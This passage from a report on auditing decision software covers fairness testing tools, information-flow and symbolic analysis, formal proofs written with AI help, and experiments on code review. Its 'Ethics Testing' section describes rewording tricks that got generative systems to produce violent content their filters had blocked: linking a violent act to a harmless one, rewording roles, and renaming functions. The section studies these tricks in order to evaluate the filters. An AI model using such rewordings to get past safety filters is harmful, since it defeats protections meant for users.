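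More elaborate search methods don't always find more discriminatory inputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) compared a random walk with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck. Simulated annealing was the fastest to find a first discriminatory input in 72% of the benchmarks, but it found the most discriminatory inputs in only 56%, against 50% for the random walk (the percentages add up to more than 100 because of ties).

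### Mapping a model before testing it

A tester who can see inside the model can do better than search around random starting points. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, a tool that first maps where a model discriminates and then draws test inputs from that map. It works on tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees and are popular for tabular data.

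The idea resembles the nine paths of the benefit program. Each route through a tree covers a range of values for every attribute, such as incomes from 300 to 1,000. Applicants who take the same route through every tree get the same output. Zhao and colleagues call such a group of inputs a box. Their example loan model has three trees with three, four and two routes, which makes 24 combinations.

Real models have far too many combinations to check every pair, so BoxQTE uses a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of logical conditions. The solver looks for two boxes with opposite outputs that contain a pair of applicants, one in each box, who differ only in the sensitive attribute. BoxQTE records which inputs in those boxes are discriminatory, excludes that pair of boxes and runs the solver again. The map is complete when the solver finds no more pairs.

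Zhao and colleagues trained 50-tree models on five public datasets and tested ten combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They compared BoxQTE with four tools that only query the model. Themis searches at random, while AFT and SG guide their search with a simpler decision tree fitted to the model's outputs. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which derives new test cases from promising ones.

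| Tool | Discriminatory inputs found (average) | Time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 503,976 | 50 seconds |
| AFT | 41,219 | 1 hour |
| ExpGA | 7,989 | 1 hour |
| Themis | 771 | 1 hour |
| SG | 294 | 1 hour |

SG's last place is surprising because an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), reports that SG generated 3.72 times more successful tests than Themis on 12 benchmarks. Rankings of these tools apparently depend considerably on the models and the time allowed.

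The map can also show that a model has no discriminatory inputs. In three of the ten combinations no tool found any, but only BoxQTE could show that none existed, which took it less than a tenth of a second. On a model trained on law students' records, AFT and SG found nothing in an hour, although random search found 75 discriminatory inputs and BoxQTE nearly a million. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) warns that a search that finds nothing does not prove fairness, and reports a model on which its own tool missed a discriminatory input that another tool found.

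BoxQTE has an advantage over competing methods because it reads the model's trees, but an outside auditor often can't do this. The computation it needs also grows steeply with the size of the model, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially.

For other kinds of model, testers still depend on search. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) present CausalFT, an add-on for existing search tools. It estimates which other attribute the sensitive one influences most, for example marital status in the case of age, and then ensures that the test cases cover varied combinations of the two. Du and Chen tried it with six search tools, four types of model and eight datasets, generating 10,000 inputs per run, and report an improvement in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. Some gains were small. When one tool was used to look for gender discrimination in a neural network trained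 on census data, adding CausalFT raised the share of discriminatory inputs from 27.2% to 28.4%.

### Applicants who could not exist

Tools that combine attribute values freely can generate unrealistic records, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Even a real record can become unrealistic when a tester changes one attribute. US census data, for instance, list some people as "husband" or "wife", so changing only the sex of a husband produces a record of a female husband.

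In *TabChange*, Dahal, Kacker and colleagues (2026) measured how often a record stays natural after one attribute is changed. They searched each dataset for values that regularly occur together and counted a changed record as natural if it still fitted those patterns. Changing only race in census records, or only race or sex in COMPAS records (US data on whether defendants reoffended), left 99% to 100% of the records natural. In the German credit data, changing age left only 43% of the 200 test records natural, and changing sex left 45%. In an artificial dataset with very strong links between attributes, nearly every changed record broke the patterns.

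The German result counts against the tool that Dahal and colleagues propose, also called TabChange. The tool changes an attribute alone if its statistical links to other attributes are weak, and otherwise adjusts the related attributes too. It classified the links in the German data as weak, so it did not adjust the other attributes, and more than half of the resulting records were unnatural. A neural network that rewrote the whole record did better, with 79% to 85% of its records natural, but its output differed much more from the original records.

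How much it matters that a test uses impossible applicants depends on the audit criteria. If a rule forbids a lender from using gender at all, two such applicants who differ only in gender and get different answers still prove that the model uses it. If the question is whether the model has harmed anyone, the same pair proves little, because no customer will ever submit those inputs and a learned model can behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data. An auditor who reports discriminatory pairs should therefore include some that could be real people.

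### Proxies that stay fixed

Changing a protected attribute in a paired test leaves its proxies unchanged. If the benefit office added a question about age to its form and the program ignored the answer, a paired test on age would never find a difference. Yet in the earlier example, younger applicants received the benefit less often, with an impact ratio of about 0.78, because they had moved house more often. Similarly, a paired test on gender would have found no difference in the old French welfare score, which had no parameter for gender, although single parents received higher scores in La Quadrature du Net's simulations.

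Galhotra and colleagues were aware of this limit. They describe loan software that uses only income and savings and so lends to older people more often. They also cite the software Amazon used to choose areas for free same-day delivery in 2016. It did not explicitly use race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when all the surrounding neighbourhoods got the service.

One answer is to change the proxies along with the attribute, as Dahal and colleagues do when the links are strong. Turning a 55-year-old applicant into a typical 25-year-old would add some house moves, and the paired test could then expose the rule about moves. But someone has to decide which differences belong to the attribute. If the women in a dataset earn less than the men, the female version of a male applicant could be given a lower income or the same one. Lowering the income tests whether the lender passes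 on the effects of unequal pay, while keeping it the same tests whether the model uses gender itself. Both tests are reasonable, but a model can pass one and fail the other.

Du and Chen impose no constraints that involve the sensitive attribute, because such constraints can be discriminatory. Their example is a gifted student who graduates from university at a very young age. A tester who rejected that student as unrealistic would not find out how the model treats such people. Dahal and colleagues object to the usual alternative, an explicit model of which attributes cause which, because the algorithms that build such models make mistakes, so experts have to check the results. I expect most auditors to need both versions of the test, with a written reason for every attribute they change.

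### Failure counts and people

The number of discriminatory inputs that a tool finds is a poor measure of how many people a system harms. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, changing the age altered the outcome for only 0.04% of possible inputs to a German credit model, yet BoxQTE listed 999,987 discriminatory inputs. In one test on the COMPAS data, the share was 2.85%, but BoxQTE listed only 31,658. The list for the credit model was about thirty times as long because that model has far more possible inputs, and it stopped near a million because the researchers had set that as the sample size.

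Percentages of the input space can also mislead, because real applicants aren't spread evenly over it. The moves rule wrongly refuses about 4% of possible inputs, but it refused 20% of the low-income applicants (40 of 200) in the example with two age groups.

The choice of testing tool also affects how many discriminatory inputs a test finds. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for making neural networks fairer and checks the results with four test generators. The number of discriminatory inputs fell by between 84% and 95% on average, depending on the generator.

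A more informative test starts from real records. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) runs a program on the records in a dataset, changes the protected attribute in each and checks whether the outcome changes. The concolic testing study does something similar with repeated random samples of 100 records. These tests estimate how many people in the dataset would have got a different decision, which is closer to what a regulator or court wants to know. The quality of the dataset limits the estimate, however, and the German credit data describe just 1,000 people. Themis can also work with a sample of realistic cases, though Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate that use.

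Even a good estimate of this kind covers only individuals who differ in one attribute. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that such methods typically show that discriminatory cases exist but do not test whether gaps between groups are statistically significant. An auditor who needs an impact ratio has to compare the outcomes of whole groups, ideally on the live system.

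### "Ethics Testing" and other kinds of harm

Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, extend metamorphic testing beyond unequal treatment to other harms, and to generative systems, which produce text, code, images or video. They start from a list of 17 ethical principles, including privacy, intellectual property and labour rights. For each principle, the tester lists criteria that the tests should cover. For "do no harm", these could be the 13 kinds of harmful content in an existing classification, such as misinformation, scams and publishing someone's private details.

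Tan and colleagues define ethics testing as taking a harmless prompt, changing it in a way that brings in something unethical, and checking whether the system still produces the content. They propose three ways of changing the prompt:

- For code, the tester asks for an edit that puts a harmful phrase into the program, for example as the name of a function.
- For other content, the tester uses a linking word such as "then" to attach a harmful event to a harmless one.
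- For prompts that assign the system a role, the tester rewords the role but leaves the harmful request in place.

The metamorphic relation is the same each time: the changed prompt should trigger a warning.

Five small case studies used dynamic testing. In the first, ChatGPT 3.5 renamed a function with a violent phrase and gave no warning. When asked to put the phrase into a printed message instead, it showed a warning but made the edit. In the second, Microsoft Designer, an image generator, blocked a direct request for a violent scene but produced one when the violence followed a harmless action in the same sentence. In the third, the design company Canva's video generator behaved the same way. In the fourth, ChatGPT blocked a request for a software requirement involving abuse, but not after the role was slightly reworded. In the fifth, Canva's tool refused to make a violent video but made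 an image from a similar prompt.

These cases show that small changes in wording can get past a filter. Tan and colleagues used only a few prompts per system and give no failure rates, so we can't tell how often this happens. Their framework for generating prompts automatically is still a draft.

The proposed oracle also has problems. ChatGPT passes the test with the printed message because a warning appeared, even though ChatGPT also produced the violent text it warned about. A system that attached a warning to every answer would pass all the tests. The relation also treats any request containing a harmful keyword as harmful, which is often wrong. Software for a child protection office, for example, has to mention abuse.

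Generative systems can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. In the third case study, Canva's video generator accepted a prompt that combined a harmless action with a violent one, but in the fifth it refused the same prompt. Testers therefore have to submit each prompt many times and compare the refusal rates.

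## Experiments on static analysis and formal proof

Static analysis tools work from the code, so their results can cover every possible applicant, whereas testing gives certain results only for the applicants tried. Information-flow analysis shows which inputs can affect a decision, and symbolic execution shows under what conditions they do. Abstract interpretation calculates limits that a program's behaviour cannot exceed, even if the program has too many paths to follow one by one. A formal proof establishes that a stated property holds, either for all inputs or for a specified population.

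### Which inputs can reach the decision

In information-flow analysis, the analyst marks an input, such as the permit type. A tool then marks every value the program copies or calculates from a marked value, and every value it sets inside a condition that depends on one. If no mark reaches the decision, the input can't affect the decision for anyone.

In the benefit program, marks from both the permit type and the number of moves reach the decision, but only through conditions. The permit type helps determine whether the program refuses at once, and the number of moves determines whether it subtracts a point. A simpler tool that followed only copying and arithmetic would therefore miss both.

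This makes the analysis a good check on rules about how data may be used. An office that promised to use addresses only for letters could show that no mark from the address reaches the decision. The analysis is less useful for judging how serious a violation is. The permit type changes the outcome for only 13 of the 200,000 possible combinations of income, children and moves, but the tool would report the same flow if the permit type changed the outcome for all of them. It would even report a flow if the program checked the permit type and then did the same thing either way.

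The tool finds no flow from age because the program never receives anyone's age. To tell whether the number of moves is a proxy for age, an analyst needs data about people as well as the code.

### Proxies inside a learned model

A learned model can combine several inputs that look harmless separately into a proxy for a protected attribute. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) developed a way to find such proxies. They count part of a model as a proxy if its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's final output. Association and influence are each measured from 0 to 1, and the analyst sets the thresholds.

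One of their examples shows why examining outputs alone may not be enough. A shop guesses from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them advertisements for baby products. To hide this, it sends the same advertisements to non-pregnant customers who rarely look at its advertising. Comparing the two groups may then show no association between pregnancy and the advertisements, but the code still contains the calculation that guesses pregnancy.

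For each expression in a model, the detection tool uses a dataset to measure the association and the influence, and it lists the expressions that exceed both thresholds. Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree that used about 48,000 US census records to predict whether someone had a high income. They had left out marital status, but the tool found that the tree used relationship status, which is nearly the same information. When they removed that as well and retrained the tree, a new proxy appeared. It picked out people of one sex who were 31 or younger and had capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. Deleting a column therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stops using the information in it.

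To test whether the tool missed any proxies, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict students' alcohol use and inserted it at random positions in another tree that predicted grades. The tool found the planted proxy every time. It can also remove a proxy by replacing part of the model with a constant. Removal changed more predictions when the planted proxy had more influence.

Someone still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a separate test with the student data, the tool reported that low study time was a proxy for alcohol use. Datta and colleagues considered this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. They were less comfortable with a model for credit card advertising that gave worse outcomes to people with more children.

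The tool mostly examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one. It also needs data on the protected attribute, which the organisation may never have collected. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, acknowledges that someone who wants to evade detection can. That weakens the example of the shop, since a company that sends decoy advertisements would probably be willing to disguise its code too.

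### The conditions for each path

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. At every condition, the tool splits the run in two and writes down what must be true of the inputs on each side. A solver checks whether any input can meet all the conditions collected so far, and the tool drops paths that no input can take. For the benefit program, the two paths that wrongly refuse someone with a recorded income below 1,200 look like this:

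```
permit = B and income = 0

not (permit = B and income = 0)
    and income < 1200 and no children and moves >= 3
```

These conditions describe exactly who is affected. The permit rule wrongly refuses 20 of the 400,000 possible inputs, and the moves rule refuses another 16,793.

The same technique can check equal treatment. The tool takes two copies of the program, gives them the same income, children and moves but different permit types, and uses the solver to search for a case in which the decisions differ. The solver might return a childless person with no income and no moves. If the office deletes the permit rule and the analyst repeats the search, the solver finds no such case. This proves that permit type alone does not change the decision, because the solver has ruled out every possible pair.

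If a program has loops, tools often stop after a fixed number of iterations, so their results cover only runs within that limit.

### What the program would have decided

People who receive a bad decision often want to know what would have changed it. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for answering such questions. An investigator starts from the log of a real decision, lets one or more inputs vary, and can then ask whether the program might have decided differently for some of those values or would have decided the same way for all of them. Soid runs the code symbolically within those limits and passes the resulting formula to a solver.

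The benefit program refuses a childless applicant with permit A, an income of 800 and four recent moves. With only two moves, the applicant would have received a grant. A different income would not have helped, because nobody without children and with four moves can get more than 1 point. A tester would need 10,000 runs, one for each possible income, to establish that no income would have led to a grant.

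Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A self-driving car entered a junction without the right of way while another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on and the two collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car. They penalised the "standard" one heavily for crashes, rewarded the "impatient" one only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" one for crashing. All three drove into the junction, so the crash didn't show which version was driving. The table shows whether each car might have stayed put in other circumstances.

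| Car | If the other car's signal could differ | If its signal and position could both differ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | yes |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes |

The answers were different for each of the three cars. Each question about the signal alone took about 8 seconds to answer. Letting the position vary over a continuous range raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the time to between two and five minutes.

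Another experiment involved a program that classified people's health risk from data including their body mass index (BMI). The program was designed for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. Someone who weighs 180 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a BMI of about 26, but the program would calculate about 0.04. The decision tree itself was correct, so analysing it alone would have missed the error. Soid analysed the whole program, including the BMI calculation, and took about four seconds to establish that some weight would have led to a high-risk classification. The investigator would still have to notice that the weight was absurd, because a calculated BMI of 30 at that height requires 147,000 pounds.

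Soid assumes that the logs are accurate, that the analysed program is the one that ran, and that it always gives the same output for the same input. Judson and colleagues mention defeat devices as a reason to check that the analysis covers the code used in operation, which for a car can mean extracting its firmware.

### Ranges in place of exact values

Some programs have too many paths for a tool to follow them all. Abstract interpretation avoids following each one by calculating with a whole range of inputs at once and merging the results wherever two paths rejoin.

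The benefit program starts applicants with a recorded income of 1,200 or more at 0 points. Their possible score ranges from 0 to 1 after the line about children, and from −1 to 1 after the line about moves. A grant requires 2 points, so the tool has shown that none of these applicants can receive the benefit. The computation needed for this analysis grows roughly with the number of lines, not the number of paths.

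For applicants with incomes below 1,200 whom the permit rule doesn't catch, the range of possible points starts at 2, widens to 2–3, and then widens to 1–3. The tool gives a warning because one point means a refusal, and the moves rule shows that the warning is correct.

If the office changes that rule so that only parents lose a point for moving, all applicants with low incomes get the benefit, because those without children keep their 2 points and parents have either 3 or 2. But after the line about children, the tool records only that each applicant has 2 or 3 points, not that the parents are the ones with 3. When it subtracts the point for moving, it again gets a range of 1 to 3 and gives a false alarm.

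The tool's design allows such mistakes so that its ranges always include everything the program can do. If it gives no warning, the fault can't occur. Testing, by contrast, finds only real failures but can miss some.

Judson and colleagues describe a common way to reduce false alarms. A tool checks whether the case behind a warning can happen, and if it can't, the tool makes its ranges more precise. In the benefit program, the tool would find that a parent with an income of 800 and three moves gets the benefit after all. It could then keep separate ranges for parents and childless applicants, and the warning would disappear.

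### Proving fairness for a population

An impact ratio depends on how common each kind of applicant is, whereas a paired test or a solver can check equal treatment without that information. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) therefore proposed proving fairness relative to a model of the population, a small program that generates random people. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) followed with their tool, FairSquare.

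The introductory example in the FairSquare paper is a hiring program that uses years of experience and college rank, but not ethnicity. The program hires applicants from the top five colleges and those with enough experience relative to their college's rank. In the population model, members of a minority tend to attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that the minority's hiring rate was less than 90% of everyone else's. When the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, the tool proved that the ratio was above 90%.

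FairSquare calculates upper and lower limits on these rates rather than their exact values. The inputs that lead to a hire form a region in a space with one dimension for each random attribute. This region can have an awkward shape, but the probability of landing in a rectangular box is easy to calculate. The tool uses a solver to find boxes that fit inside the region without overlapping and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower limit on the chance of being hired. Filling the rest of the space in the same way gives an upper limit. The tool keeps adding boxes until the limits show whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.

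For the main experiment, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 models on income data and added modified versions of two of them that favoured women. They imagined an employer using these 13 programs to decide whether to offer a high or a low salary. A program was fair if the proportion of women given high salaries was more than 85% of the proportion of men. They tested each program with three population models: one in which all attributes were independent, and two Bayesian networks, which represent how attributes such as sex and working hours depend on one another. The second network also had a constraint linking two attributes. The table shows some of the 39 verdicts, with total run times.

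| Program | Independent attributes | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 4 conditions | fair, 2 s | unfair, 3 s | unfair, 9 s |
| Decision tree with 16 conditions | fair, 10 s | unfair, 22 s | unfair, 53 s |
| The same tree, modified to favour women | fair, 8 s | fair, 40 s | fair, 110 s |
| Support vector machine with 6 inputs | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

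FairSquare classified 21 of the 39 problems as fair and 11 as unfair, and timed out on the other seven. Each of the two main stages had a limit of 900 seconds.

None of the decision trees used sex as an input, yet several were unfair because other inputs acted as proxies for it. The modified tree applied a rudimentary form of affirmative action by giving female applicants a 15% chance of having a low-salary decision changed to a high-salary one. This made the tree fair in all three populations and reduced its accuracy on the training data from 79% to 76%.

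Every verdict was "fair" when the attributes were independent. This was inevitable, because a program that ignores sex must treat men and women alike on average if sex is unrelated to everything else. Six of the 11 programs that passed with independent attributes were unfair in at least one of the networks.

### Neural networks

The neural networks in this experiment were tiny. FairSquare proved two networks, each with two inputs and one or two hidden nodes, fair in every population, taking between 22 seconds and nearly eight minutes. It reached no verdict on a network with three inputs and two hidden nodes.

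Neural networks are hard to analyse because of their nodes. A typical node calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if positive and zero otherwise, so it works like a condition in a program. A network with 100 such nodes can have up to 2^100 combinations of conditions, more than 10^30. Calculating with ranges avoids checking each combination separately but loses precision. Suppose two nodes both output the same number between 0 and 1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a simple range calculation gives −1 to 1. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow from layer to layer.

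One alternative is to accept a small risk of a wrong verdict. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, a tool that estimates fairness by drawing random people from the population model. Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair can give a wrong verdict, but when comparing the two, the researchers set the permitted error so low that it made almost no practical difference. VeriFair is more like dynamic testing than like FairSquare, and a larger network mainly makes each of its runs slower.

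Some formal methods prove narrower claims. FairProof's certificates, for example, cover only inputs like the customer's own. The 2025 concolic testing study of neural networks went back to searching for discriminatory inputs. In 2026, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* also relied on test generators to check its repaired networks.

Progress on tree-based models is easier to see. In 2017, FairSquare's largest decision tree had 44 conditions. By 2025, Zhao and colleagues could prove that some models with 50 trees had no discriminatory inputs. Their proofs concerned equal treatment, though, which doesn't require a population model.

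An organisation that wants proofs about its decisions therefore has a practical reason to choose decision trees or written rules over a neural network. Even Datta and colleagues, whose search for proxies needs no proof about the whole model, left deep networks for future work because the programs would be too large.

### The cost of proof

FairSquare and soid reason automatically, but the properties of large programs often require longer proofs, which experts used to write largely by hand. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, are eight times as long as the program, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports, and few benefit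 offices could have paid for work on the scale of either project.

AI has greatly weakened this objection. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small, reliable program checks every step. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 points at which test programs call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, the program exits normally for any input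 under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian software news site OpenNET, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Each library already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's system turned these tests into statements to prove, and Claude then proved them for all inputs up to the size limit. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

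*AlphaProof Code*, by Google researchers (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026), covers more than crashes. It reports that AI agents proved key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including secrecy and authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that the checker can't verify in the same way, because they state what the proof is supposed to show and how the processor behaves. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

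These projects were about security, but the same methods should work for the rules of a benefit system, which are often simpler than cryptographic code. Deciding what to prove may now take the most effort.

### Writing the property down

Anthropic could take the property "the program does not crash" from existing tests because it is useful for almost any software. The benefit program never crashes, and Claude could prove this for all 400,000 inputs without revealing any of the program's three faults.

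Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Finding them with a formal proof requires someone to make those rules explicit.

Formal proof is easier when a written standard can serve as the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows its published technical standard. A statute can serve the same purpose where it is exact, as with an income limit of 1,200, but a phrase such as "reasonable efforts to find work" is much less help. Judson and colleagues warn that specifications for decision systems often raise questions of law and policy that have no agreed answers.

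Language models can write specifications too. According to ScienceToStartup, a study found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, while the benchmark's own scoring accepted 81.3%. But those were programming problems, and a specification for the benefit program requires knowledge that isn't in the code. A specification that mentions only *recorded* income would overlook the missing values. If somebody adds that 9,999 means "unknown" and that the office must not automatically refuse people with that value, the proof fails and reveals the fault. Only a person who knows the register, or a model with access to its documentation, is likely to add this.

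Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the system. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but FairSquare's results support their point. The same decision tree was fair in one population and unfair in another, and the proof was valid both times.

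A population can also change after the proof. In the invented office, the impact ratio of about 0.78 fails the four-fifths rule. If rents become more stable and the moves rule then refuses 25% of younger low-income applicants rather than 30%, the ratio rises to 75/90, or about 0.83, and the same program passes. A rise in rents could reverse this. Whoever writes the population model must also choose whether it describes applicants or everyone entitled to apply. Those groups may differ if some people have heard that the office refuses applicants like them.

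An auditor who receives such a proof should also ask for the population model, compare it with recent applications, and repeat the comparison as the applicants change.

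## Experiments on people reading code

People who review code can compare it directly with a law or policy, without first turning that law or policy into an oracle or a specification, as tests and proofs require. Experimenters have measured how many faults people find by reading code, mostly in small programs with ordinary bugs.

### How a review works

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) traces formal code inspection to a process Michael Fagan published in 1976. An organiser first collects the code and the documents it should match, which for the benefit office would include the statute and the description of the register. Each reviewer reads the material alone, and then they all meet to agree on what counts as a fault. One of them records every fault and its place in the code. IEEE 1028, a standard for software reviews, sets out similar steps.

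Most software companies now use a lighter version, in which colleagues comment online on each change to a program. An auditor also needs to read the unchanged code, because a review of changes alone would miss a harmful rule that nobody has edited for ten years.

Reviewers often work from a checklist. For decision software, it could ask which law authorises each condition and what each input contains when data are missing. Another technique, stepwise abstraction, makes the reader write down what each small block of code computes and combine these notes into a description of the whole program. The reader then compares the description with the specification. For the benefit program, the notes could look like this:

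| Part of the program | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Condition about the permit | Refuses holders of permit B with a recorded income of 0 |
| Line about income | Gives 2 points for a recorded income below 1,200, otherwise none |
| Lines about children and moves | Adds 1 point for children, subtracts 1 for three or more moves |
| Final condition | Grants the benefit to anyone with at least 2 points |

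Together, they describe a program that grants the benefit to people with a recorded income below 1,200, except holders of permit B with a recorded income of 0 and childless people with three or more recent moves. The law has neither exception. It also doesn't contain the word "recorded", so a careful reader should ask what the register records when it has no data.

### Rules that work as intended

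Suppose the permit rule is deliberate, and the office's written requirements tell the programmers to refuse these applicants. A tester who takes the expected results from those requirements will judge the refusal correct, and a proof that the program meets them will succeed. A reviewer who reads the code alongside the statute can still ask where the rule comes from, and will find no legal basis for it.

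Testers and tools can also catch the rule if someone gives them the law to check against, but a person reading the code can notice a condition that nobody thought to look for.

This works only if the reader knows the law. A programmer who sees the permit rule may reasonably assume that some regulation requires it, while a benefits lawyer may be unable to read the code. They may need to review it together.

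### Reading compared with testing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* by Basili and Selby (1985) is the best-known comparison of code reading with testing. It appeared first as a technical report and two years later in a journal. Basili and Selby recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 advanced students in two groups. The study used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 faults in total. Some faults were the original programmers' mistakes and others were planted.

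Each participant used code reading by stepwise abstraction, functional testing and structural testing, each on a different program. In functional testing, participants used the specification to choose inputs, including values at the edges of the permitted ranges. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make the program execute every statement.

| | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
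|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found per program, professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| Faults found per program, first student group | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| Faults found per program, second student group | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| Share of interface faults found, all participants | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Share of control faults found, all participants | 43% | 67% | 49% |

The professionals did best with code reading, even though they had mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. They also found faults faster by reading, 3.3 per hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. Among the students, reading had no significant advantage over functional testing.

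An interface fault is a wrong assumption in one part of a program about something outside that part. The benefit program has one because it treats every number from the register as a real income, so it makes sense that reading the code is a good way to find the problem with missing values. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path for some input. The permit rule resembles a control fault, and a functional tester who tried the lowest possible income with both permits would find it.

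Many of the faults the testers missed were ones they had triggered but not noticed. Their inputs triggered 68% of the faults on average, but they noticed only about 70% of those. The professionals were also overconfident, estimating that they had found 75% of the faults when they had found about 50%. After code reading, their estimates tended to be higher when they had found more faults, but after functional testing their estimates were unrelated to their results, which is a reason not to rely on a tester's feeling that the work is complete.

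Later experiments did not confirm that reading is better. Roper, Wood and Miller, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, had 47 students apply similar methods to small C programs and found the methods about equally effective. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran their experiment eight times with 455 students in total, and included reading in six of the runs. On average, reading found 47% of the faults, while two kinds of testing found 79% and 78%.

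The scoring in that experiment favoured testing. A tester got credit for choosing an input that could reveal a fault, while a reader had to report the fault. If the testers had overlooked 30% of the visible failures, as Basili and Selby's testers did, their 79% would have fallen to about 55%, much closer to the readers' 47%.

Reading was also the least predictable method. It did much worse than testing on two of the three programs and only slightly worse on the third, and Juristo and colleagues could not explain why. The professionals in the older experiment may have read so well because they had ten years of experience on average, although Basili and Selby saw little sign that experience helped more with reading than with testing.

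### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change that contained two security vulnerabilities. One was an error message that revealed sensitive information, and the other was a weak encryption algorithm. Participants who were told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those who got no special instructions.

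Two more groups got the same instruction and a security checklist. The checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the code. Earlier experiments with checklists had produced mixed results.

An audit team can apply this with little effort by asking reviewers to look for rules without a legal basis, rather than asking whether the code is good. It is unknown whether that instruction would work as well as the one about security, because recognising a legal problem may require knowledge that programmers don't have.

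### Two methods on the same system

Security researchers have also checked how far different methods find the same faults. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of a small social website, each built by a different professional team from the same specification in 30 hours. Finifter read the code of all nine and confirmed each suspected vulnerability by exploiting it. The researchers then attacked the running websites with an automated black-box tool.

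The two methods found 91 vulnerabilities in total. Code review found 71 and the tool found 39, with only 19 in common. The overlap was usually even smaller, because 18 of those 19 were in a single version that lacked protection against a common type of attack. In the other eight versions, the methods had one vulnerability in common out of 58.

Finifter and Wagner also looked at why the review missed 20 vulnerabilities that the tool found. In eight cases, Finifter had found a similar vulnerability elsewhere in the same program, so he probably knew what to look for but overlooked it. Another eight were in ready-made framework code, which he had not read. The remaining four may have been beyond his skills or knowledge. The experiment had only one reviewer, so it can't show how much a second would have found.

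*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares four methods on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. Researchers and students attacked the running system by hand, either with planned test cases or by exploring freely. The researchers also used tools that attacked it automatically and tools that analysed its code, but nobody reviewed the whole code by reading it.

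The static analysis tools found more than 820 vulnerabilities, almost none of which the other methods found. Free exploration found roughly 200, planned tests fewer than 40 and the automated attacks about 25. These totals don't measure importance. The static tools found 233 instances of one weakness that the researchers considered less severe, while free exploration found 100 places where an attacker could insert a harmful script.

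All these experiments measured how well people find ordinary bugs and security vulnerabilities. In the comparisons of reading with testing, the specification was correct by definition, and participants looked for places where the program departed from it. An unlawful rule in a benefit system may match its specification, so an auditor can't use the percentages to estimate how likely a reviewer is to notice such a rule.

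### Lawyers reading code

Catala is a programming language for turning statutes into software. Its code sits next to the passages of law it implements, so lawyers can check the code against the law. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, includes an informal study in which French lawyers took a two-hour crash course and then read code based on US tax law. The researchers had deliberately put a bug in the code.

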